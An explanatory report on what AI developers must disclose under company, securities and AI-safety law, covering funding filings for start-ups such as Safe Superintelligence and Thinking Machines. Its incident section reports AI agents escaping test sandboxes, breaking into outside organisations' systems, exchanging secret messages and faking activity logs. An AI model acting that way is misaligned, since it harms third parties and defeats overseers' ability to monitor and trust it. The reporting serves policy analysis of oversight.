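The certificate of incorporation can help a reader check a leaked valuation. Investors in start-ups usually buy preferred stock, which ranks ahead of ordinary shares, and the certificate usually gives each series' original price and the number of shares the company may issue. Gracia Group's *Thinking Machines* (2025), a broker's offer of shares in the start-up of that name, gives a price of $283.41 a share in the last funding round and a valuation of $12 billion. Those figures imply about 42.3 million shares in total, of which investors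 who put in $2 billion would have bought about 7.1 million. If the certificate authorises far fewer than 7.1 million preferred shares at that price, the reported figures are probably wrong. A high enough number would make them plausible but would not prove them, because a company can authorise shares that it never sells.

Form D is a short notice of a private share sale, due within 15 days of the first sale. Innolope's *Sufficiently Advanced, Inc* summarises one start-up's notice, which reported on 1 May 2026 that the company had raised $6,099,982. The notice also named an executive and three directors. The form has a field for the company's revenue range, but a company can tick a box to decline to disclose it.

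Filings by Beta, an American aircraft maker, show how much more a company must publish when it goes public. Beta filed a five-page Form D on 12 September 2025 and a 713-page S-1 on 29 September.

A company can also raise money without filing a Form D. The usual exemption for private sales does not depend on filing the form, and a company can instead use a more general exemption in the Securities Act that requires no form. Some start-ups avoid filing to keep a funding round quiet, so the absence of a Form D on EDGAR does not mean that a company raised no money.

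### The list of owners at the Treasury

None of these documents names a start-up's owners. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, briefly required most American companies to report their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. The reporting rule took effect in January 2024. It covered about 32 million companies, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, 2026). The government exempted all American companies in March 2025, leaving about 20,000 foreign ones.

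The exemption became permanent in August 2026. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes the old rule as a burden on millions of law-abiding small businesses and announces that FinCEN will delete the data it already holds on Americans. Leddy's *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule* reports that supporters of the law had argued it would help authorities uncover abuse of shell companies.

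The public lost little, because it never had access to the list, which was open to law enforcement agencies and some banks. SSI probably had to report, since it was formed in 2024 and the exemption for large businesses required more than $5 million in American sales.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence Inc (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Gleanmark's *Safe Superintelligence Inc*, a copy of US trademark records, lists SSI as a corporation in Palo Alto. "Corporation" could mean an ordinary company or a public benefit corporation (PBC), so a reader would need its certificate of incorporation to be sure. SSI applied for three trademarks on 15 May 2025, including its own name for research services, and Gleanmark lists two trademark proceedings against it. The papers in such disputes are generally public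 and can include facts about a business that company filings don't have to disclose.

The press has reported far more about SSI, but its figures do not fit together.

- In September 2024 SSI raised over $1 billion, all in cash, from investors including Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital, according to Axios' *Ilya Sutskever's AI startup raises more than $1 billion* (2024).
- In 2025 it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product*, which cites the Financial Times for the valuation.
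- In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia made a "substantial" investment, but neither company disclosed the amount, as Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reported. Other news outlets put it at $5 billion.

These add up to a little over $8 billion. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives a total of $7 billion, apparently including Nvidia's money. That would leave only $2 billion for the first two rounds, which raised over $3 billion. A Chinese report, 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026), cites the data company PitchBook for a total of $7 billion before Nvidia invested. If so, SSI has raised about $12 billion, nearly $4 billion of it in rounds that these reports do not describe. Form D notices could settle much of this if SSI filed one for each round.

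Even the size of SSI's staff is uncertain. Globes reported over 50 employees in August, while 智东西 had counted 33 people on the company's LinkedIn page a month earlier. LinkedIn counts miss employees who don't keep a profile, so the higher figure may well be right.

SSI's plans are even harder to check. Globes reported that an investor, Gavin Baker, said in late August that SSI intended to launch its first language model by early the following week. No launch appears to have followed. A private company has no duty to correct an investor who misstates its plans, or to explain a delay. SSI also did not have to file a Form 8-K, as a listed company would have, when Gross left in June 2025 and Sutskever became chief executive.

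### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab. A copy of its Wikipedia article, *Thinking Machines Lab*, describes it as a public benefit corporation founded in February 2025. If it incorporated in Delaware that month, its stockholders should receive a first benefit statement by February 2027. Nasdaq Private Market's *Thinking Machines Lab Stock*, a page for people trading private shares, gives 2024 as the founding year, so the deadline could be earlier, depending on the date on the company's certificate of incorporation.

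Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) reports that Thinking Machines raised close to $2 billion in its first funding round at a valuation of $10 billion. Other accounts give a valuation of $12 billion because they include the new investment, which the $10 billion figure excludes. Bloomberg's sources asked for anonymity because the information was private, and the company declined to comment.

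The next round has been harder to follow. In September 2026, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported, citing one person, that the company was seeking "at least $1 billion" from investors. They would value it at $40 billion or more, not counting their new money. Most outlets repeated the $1 billion. According to *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026), The Information also reported a target of $5 billion to $6 billion, with Nvidia supplying about half. The words "at least" made the first figure consistent with that target, but the figure gave almost no indication of the round's likely size.

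In November, Mira Murati's start-up was still preparing a $5 billion funding round, and a third of its team had left, some for Meta, according to a Russian news report (Стаценко, *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*). No public filing would reveal either fact, because a company files Form D only after selling securities, and the form has no line for the number of employees.

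Thinking Machines has voluntarily disclosed more about its technology than the law requires it to disclose about its business. When it released its first foundation model, Inkling, in July 2026, it acknowledged that other models were stronger. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company had also used data generated by Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, in the final phase of training.

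### How many investors a company can have before it must register

A US start-up with many shareholders may have to publish reports even if its shares are not listed. Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act requires a company to register with the SEC if, on the last day of its financial year, it has more than $10 million in assets and a class of shares with either at least 2,000 holders of record or at least 500 who are not accredited investors. Accredited investors are, roughly, institutions and wealthy individuals. The company must register within 120 days of that date and then file annual and quarterly reports, as listed companies do.

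A company that has raised billions easily meets the asset test, so only the number of holders matters. Until 2012 the limit was 500 holders of any kind, which helped push Google and Facebook to go public. Google passed the limit in 2003 and filed its S-1 on 29 April 2004, the last day of the 120-day deadline. Its founders told investors that the deadline had sped up their decision to go public. Facebook expected to pass the limit in 2011 and filed its S-1 in February 2012. Congress raised the limit that April.

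Congress also excluded from the section 12(g) count shares that employees receive as pay in sales exempt from registration. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees who own such shares, 150 investment funds, and four pooled vehicles with 90 investors each. It has 3,510 investors in total, but only 154 count under section 12(g), because the employees are excluded and each vehicle normally counts as one holder. An employee's shares can start to count once an outsider buys them, which gives a company a reason to restrict sales.

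Gracia Group offered up to $10 million of Thinking Machines shares through one of these vehicles, with a minimum of $100,000 per buyer. As many as 100 people could have invested while adding only one name to the company's shareholder list. SSI's backers include OurCrowd, an Israeli platform that pools individuals' money.

If a company knows, or has reason to know, that people are using a form of ownership primarily to get around section 12(g), an SEC rule requires it to count the underlying investors. But an investment vehicle usually has other purposes, such as letting people buy a stake too small for the company to sell them directly. The rule is therefore hard to enforce, and a start-up with a few dozen employees and large institutional backers can remain private almost indefinitely.

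### Accounts for employees and stockholders

Rule 701, an SEC rule, lets a private company pay staff in shares or options without registering those securities. A company that issues more than $10 million worth in 12 months must give the recipients financial statements and a description of the risks. Option holders must receive these before they exercise their options. The financial statements need not be audited if the company has no audited ones, and the company can make employees promise to keep them confidential.

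Google broke this rule before its IPO. The SEC found in 2005 that the company had issued over $80 million in options without giving employees the required financial information, partly because it feared the figures would reach competitors. Google settled without paying a fine. The case suggests that companies see even limited disclosure to staff as a risk, and that the penalty for avoiding it can be small.

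Section 220 of Delaware's company law also lets stockholders with a proper purpose inspect company records. In March 2025 Delaware narrowed this right mainly to a list of formal documents, including board minutes and three years of annual financial statements. Emails are now much harder to obtain. A company can require stockholders to keep the records confidential as a condition of inspection, and many start-ups ask employees to waive the right when they accept shares.

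### Whether firms of this size should stay private

Safe Superintelligence gives a version of the argument for staying private on its website. It has one goal and one product, and says its business model protects its work on safety from short-term commercial pressure, so that it can "scale in peace". Elon Musk made a similar argument in 2018, when he wanted to take his car company, Tesla, private. He told staff that quarterly reporting pushed Tesla towards decisions that suited the quarter and not the long term, but he listed SpaceX on the stock market in 2026.

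Companies can reduce quarterly pressure by reporting less often, so it is a weak reason to publish nothing. DeepMind files accounts only once a year, and nobody trades its shares on the results. The trade-secrets argument is stronger for a laboratory such as SSI. SSI has no sales, so its accounts would mostly show spending on salaries and computing. Those figures wouldn't reveal its algorithms, but a competitor could use them to estimate the scale of its experiments.

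Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, put the opposing case in a 2021 speech about companies "going dark". She argued that private companies had become large enough to affect the whole economy while investors, employees and the public knew little about them. She wanted the SEC to reconsider how section 12(g) counts holders. Elisabeth de Fontenay, a law professor at Duke University, argued in 2017 that private companies benefit from information that listed companies pay to produce, for example when investors use a listed competitor's accounts to value a start-up.

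Defenders of the present rules can reasonably argue that investors like Nvidia and funds able to invest $1 billion can demand whatever information they want, but this argument does not cover an employee paid in shares or someone who buys into a pooled vehicle. Lee's argument also fits AI developers well because section 12(g) counts people, not money or influence. Her remedy would still do little for someone worried about safety. Published accounts might show how much SSI spent, but not whether it had fulfilled its promise to keep safety ahead of its models' capabilities.

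### DeepSeek and the Chinese company register

DeepSeek, the developer of R1, is also a private company. China's National Enterprise Credit Information Publicity System, a free online register, discloses more about its ownership than an American state would. In early 2025 the register showed that DeepSeek's main company, based in Hangzhou, was founded in July 2023 with registered capital of 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). A partnership held 99 per cent of the company, and the founder, Liang Wenfeng, held 1 per cent directly. Journalists who traced the chain of ownership calculated that Liang held about 84 per cent in all.

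The register is much less useful for finances. Chinese companies must file an annual report by 30 June, and the authorities publicly list those that do not. But each company chooses whether the public can see its revenue, profit, assets, debts and number of employees.

Registered capital is a poor substitute for those figures, since it records what the owners have agreed to contribute as share capital. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run for its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, four times its registered capital. The estimate attracted worldwide attention but left out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of chips. Full accounts could have shown roughly how much those cost. Without them, outsiders had to rely on DeepSeek's technical report and guesses about how many chips it had.

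### Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and MiniMax, which makes chatbots and video models, listed there the next day. Their prospectuses contained accounts for years when both companies were private.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2023 | ¥124.5 million | $3.5 million |
| Revenue, 2024 | ¥312.4 million | $30.5 million |
| Research and development, 2024 | ¥2,195 million | $189 million |
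| Net loss, 2024 | ¥2,958 million | $465 million |
| Latest revenue in the prospectus | ¥190.9 million (first half of 2025) | $53.4 million (first nine months of 2025) |

Zhipu spent seven times its revenue on research in 2024, and MiniMax spent about six times. Outsiders cannot calculate this ratio for DeepSeek, SSI or Thinking Machines. MiniMax's net loss, like Anthropic's, needs careful interpretation. Excluding share-based pay, changes in the value of investors' preferred shares and other items, it was about $244 million, just over half the reported net loss.

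The prospectuses also described legal and political risks. Zhipu had to explain its place on the US government's Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology, and MiniMax had to explain a copyright lawsuit by Disney and other film studios.

Hong Kong, like the SEC, lets some technology companies apply confidentially to list. The public received the two companies' near-final prospectuses only about three weeks before trading began, slightly less time than it had with Anthropic's. Once companies are listed, Hong Kong's main market requires them to report results only twice a year, within two months of the end of the half-year and three months of the end of the full year. The effect of an event in early January may therefore not appear in the accounts until the end of August.

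## One safety incident under each legal form, and the AI laws that apply to all

Most of what a company must publish because of its legal form concerns money. Several similar incidents in 2026 show how the same rules apply to safety. During security tests, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered the real systems of outside organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic were private at the time, while Meta and Google's parent were listed on the stock market. Yet almost everything the public knows about the incidents comes from voluntary statements, press reports and one of the victims.

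### Who disclosed the incidents

On 16 July Hugging Face, a private company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own and had escaped from an internal test of hacking skills, as Arnold and Llerena recount in their legal analysis *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026).

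OpenAI's news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began the search on 23 July, found three incidents by the next day, contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, so outsiders cannot count on victims to reveal such incidents.

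Meta also disclosed an incident on 5 August, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. In September, The Indian Express reported one involving Google in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

| Developer | Legal form at the time | First statement | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private PBC under a nonprofit | 21 July | OpenAI's own report |
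| Anthropic | Private PBC | 30 July | Anthropic's own report |
| Meta | Listed company | 5 August | Statement to the press |
| Google | Part of a listed company | September | Press reports, which Google confirmed |

Anthropic, though private, gave far more detail than Meta. It stated how many test runs it had reviewed (141,006), which models were involved and how each behaved when signs emerged that its target was real. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the company's incident, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026). Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) quotes a statement in which Meta compared the event to incidents that other companies had already reported.

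In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, mainly because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In its September assessment, it withdrew that explanation and judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. A further scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

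Anyone who read only the July report would therefore have been wrong about both the number of incidents and their main cause. No AI law or company law seems to have required the correction. Anthropic also agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate for at least eight weeks and talk to Anthropic's employees.

OpenAI also allowed an outside investigation, by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, but on narrower terms. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. The site adds that Reuters later linked OpenAI to another incident in May, which the company had not disclosed.

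On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute revealed one more case, in which Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

In late July the public broadcaster KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean they had had no such incidents. Within two months, such incidents at both Meta and Google had come to light. There was little reason to expect Google to volunteer this information, because the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, had found no public framework at Google DeepMind for reporting serious incidents.

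### Why the SEC's cybersecurity item may not apply

Since December 2023, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K has required listed companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The SEC wrote the item for attacks on the company that files the report, not for cases where that company's model hacks another company.

The definition requires an unauthorised occurrence that happens on or through the company's information systems and also puts those systems, or the information in them, at risk. When Meta's model entered a stranger's systems, the attack may well have run through Meta's computers, which would meet the first condition. The second condition is not met if only the stranger's data was at risk.

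The answer could change in two cases. The SEC counts systems a company uses as well as those it owns, so a break-in at one of Meta's own suppliers might qualify. A model might also move through its developer's network before leaving it. OpenAI's models did this, according to KQED, so a listed company in OpenAI's position would have had a harder decision. It could still have argued that nothing "unauthorised" happened because its own staff were running the test, though that argument is weak if they had forbidden the model to leave.

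A company has to disclose an incident that fits the definition only if it is material. Meta had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, so a clean-up costing $10 million would equal 0.005 per cent of that. A new regulation or damage to its reputation could matter more, but a company can reasonably conclude that one contained incident would not sway an investor.

Meta and Alphabet could have reported the incidents voluntarily in an 8-K under Item 8.01. They also had to update their risk factors in the quarterly reports due by 9 November if the risks had materially changed. Anyone can search EDGAR for such an 8-K or compare the new risk factors with the old ones. The Facebook and Google+ cases about misleading risk warnings were relevant to both companies' filings and to the prospectus Anthropic wrote that autumn.

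If the organisation that a model broke into is listed, it must consider whether to file its own 8-K. Data breach laws may also require it to notify people whose personal details were exposed. These duties fall mainly on the organisation that held the data, which may not know whose model was responsible.

### The incident at a nonprofit, a private PBC and a start-up

Suppose the same break-in happened in July 2026 at a developer of each legal form. The table gives the first routine document that might mention it, assuming that each developer's financial year is the calendar year and that none reports the break-in in an 8-K.

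| Legal form | Document | Latest date | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed company | Form 10-Q for July to September | 9 November 2026 | Anyone |
| British subsidiary | Accounts for 2026 | 30 September 2027 | Anyone |
| Private PBC (OpenAI Group) | First benefit statement | Late October 2027 | Stockholders |
| Nonprofit | Form 990 for 2026 | Mid-November 2027 | Anyone |
| Ordinary start-up | None | None | Nobody |

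The company could lawfully leave the incident out of every one of these documents, so the dates make the system look better than it is. The 10-Q and the British accounts have to cover only material changes and main risks, and Form 990 has no question about the safety of a charity's products. If the nonprofit paid the victim compensation, the sum might be reported only as part of a larger expense line.

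A PBC would most naturally disclose such an incident in its benefit statement, but a board that chose to measure safety by the number of tests run could count the test that went wrong as progress.

An ordinary start-up such as Safe Superintelligence would not have to tell the public about a serious safety incident. Its investors might have a contractual right to hear about one, but they would probably have to keep it confidential.

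OpenAI's structure gave California's attorney general some leverage, because he supervises its nonprofit and has a right to timely information under the 2025 agreement. He announced an investigation into the hack. Any answers go to his office first, and he doesn't have to publish them.

### What California's SB 53 requires

AI laws base duties on what a company trains, so a charity and a listed company with identical models have the same obligations. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). Anyone who has trained or started to train one is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than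 $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

When a frontier developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a short report with facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their tests for catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. They can redact trade secrets and security details but must describe what they removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow.

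All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send Cal OES summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Companies submit the incident reports and risk summaries through a confidential portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

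The public cannot obtain these reports because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. That report may contain only anonymised and combined information, so a reader might learn how many incidents there were but not whose models caused them.

The case for confidentiality is reasonable, because a public report could help other attackers or expose trade secrets, and a company that expects bad publicity may search less hard for problems. Anthropic found its incidents only because it chose to look. Arnold and Llerena accept the need for confidentiality but argue that governments should be able to share some findings with the public. They point out that once the Hugging Face breach was public, outside experts, including employees of rival companies, asked many of the most useful questions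 about it.

SB 53 also forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Private companies therefore have a duty to be honest with the public, similar to the duty listed companies have to investors but on a much narrower subject.

### Whether the incidents counted under SB 53

State officials decided that the OpenAI incident did not have to be reported. On 10 August a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. According to the same article, the law did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta either.

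The reason is SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Three require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, death or injury after a developer loses control of one, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law reserves "catastrophic" for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage, and none of the known incidents came close to either threshold.

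The fourth category requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit deception. This exclusion is narrower than KQED's reading, which was that the law excludes safety tests like OpenAI's, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking and not deception. Arnold and Llerena think OpenAI's incident arguably meets this part of the legal test.

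They doubted the other parts, partly because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Mission Local reports that the investigation by METR and Redwood Research has since found that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That makes the case for deception much stronger than it was when the state official testified. It is still debatable whether the incident also showed "materially increased" catastrophic risk. Anthropic's four cases fit the category less well because Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in them.

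Arnold and Llerena point out that a company may therefore need a full investigation to know whether the legal test requires it to send the first short report. They propose requiring reports of surprising capabilities or security failures before anyone is hurt, and covering unreleased models more fully. This would produce many more reports about minor events, so they would keep most of them brief and let companies send some at regular intervals.

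OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out recommendations that include wider incident reporting and mandatory independent testing. The recommendations are not yet law.

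### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have followed California's model of requiring published safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Both new laws take effect in January 2027.

| Law | What the public can read | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, anonymised incident totals from 2027 | Incident reports within 15 days, summaries of internal risks |
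| New York RAISE Act | Safety frameworks | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety frameworks | Incident reports |
| EU AI Act | Summaries of training data, a list of the most capable models | Technical documents, reports of serious incidents |

New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so the same break-ins would probably not be reportable under any of the three laws. For incidents that are reportable, New York's shorter deadline would make a real difference to officials. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July. Had they been reportable, New York would have required a report by 27 July and California by 8 August. Anthropic published its account on 30 July, between those two dates. Deadlines also don't help with incidents that a company hasn't noticed, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the one from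 January.

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. Large developers must have one every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could check whether a company had followed its own framework, which financial auditors don't do for a 10-K. How much outsiders benefit will depend on how much of the auditor's findings they can read.

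The EU's AI Act covers more models than California's law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, which must publish a list of such models. The developer must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that a voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines based on severity, as SB 53 does.

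The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. It sets no minimum number of victims or dollar amount of damage, so a break-in that exposed personal data could plausibly qualify. It is less clear whether the Act covers a test, because it exempts research and testing on a model before its release. A company could rely on that exemption for any model still in development. But the Act also requires developers to assess systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use, which would make little sense if the Act didn't cover anything before release.

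Incident reports in Europe are also confidential. The Commission can share information with foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements, so American officials might learn about an American company's incident without the American public being told.

### Thresholds that outsiders cannot check

An outsider who wants to know whether SB 53 applies to a model must know how much computing went into it. A common estimate multiplies three numbers:

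training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable values inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below SB 53's threshold of 10^26. With 600 billion parameters, it would take 1.08 × 10^26 and exceed the threshold. Leading developers rarely publish their models' parameter or token counts. SB 53 also counts later training, such as reinforcement learning (in which a model improves by trial and error), which this estimate leaves out.

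In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, added that many were far below that figure, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The count includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, so it is comparable with California's.

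Anthropic remains a frontier developer if even one of its models has passed the threshold, and it publishes detailed reports on its models whether or not the law requires them. But SB 53 requires companies to report on new releases and notify the state of incidents only for frontier models. For smaller models, it encourages companies to report incidents but doesn't require it. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, inferred that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below the threshold, while the Mythos and Fable models may be above it. If he is right, California would not have required a report on two of Anthropic's four incidents, even if someone had died, because they involved models below the threshold.

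Stock market filings help a little. SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic was renting about 325,000 processors. If each performed 10^15 operations a second and ran at 40 per cent of capacity, they could reach 10^26 operations in about nine days. This shows that Anthropic can easily train a model above the threshold, but not which of its models exceed it. Anthropic had been listed for two weeks when Kaplan wrote, so the ban on misleading investors also gave it a reason to be accurate about computing, if investors would consider the subject important.

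Filings are much more useful for settling the revenue test. Anthropic's accounts show revenue far above $500 million, and the prospectuses of Zhipu and MiniMax show revenue far below it for 2024. A private company's revenue may be known only from leaks. OpenAI's leaked figures differed by $20 billion, but both were above the threshold. The result is uncertain mainly for fast-growing start-ups near the threshold, which also have the fewest public documents. New York has opened registration for large developers, and a public register would at least show which companies consider themselves covered.

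Revenue is also a poor measure of a laboratory's capabilities. Safe Superintelligence has raised billions of dollars but has no sales. If it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and no large company controlled it, it would have to report critical incidents to California. It would not have to publish a safety framework or submit summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, even if it built one of the most capable models in the world and never released it.

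Legislators cannot easily tell who is covered either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the main decisions in putting the law into practice. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change SB 53's definitions, and must aim for ones that people outside the company can verify.
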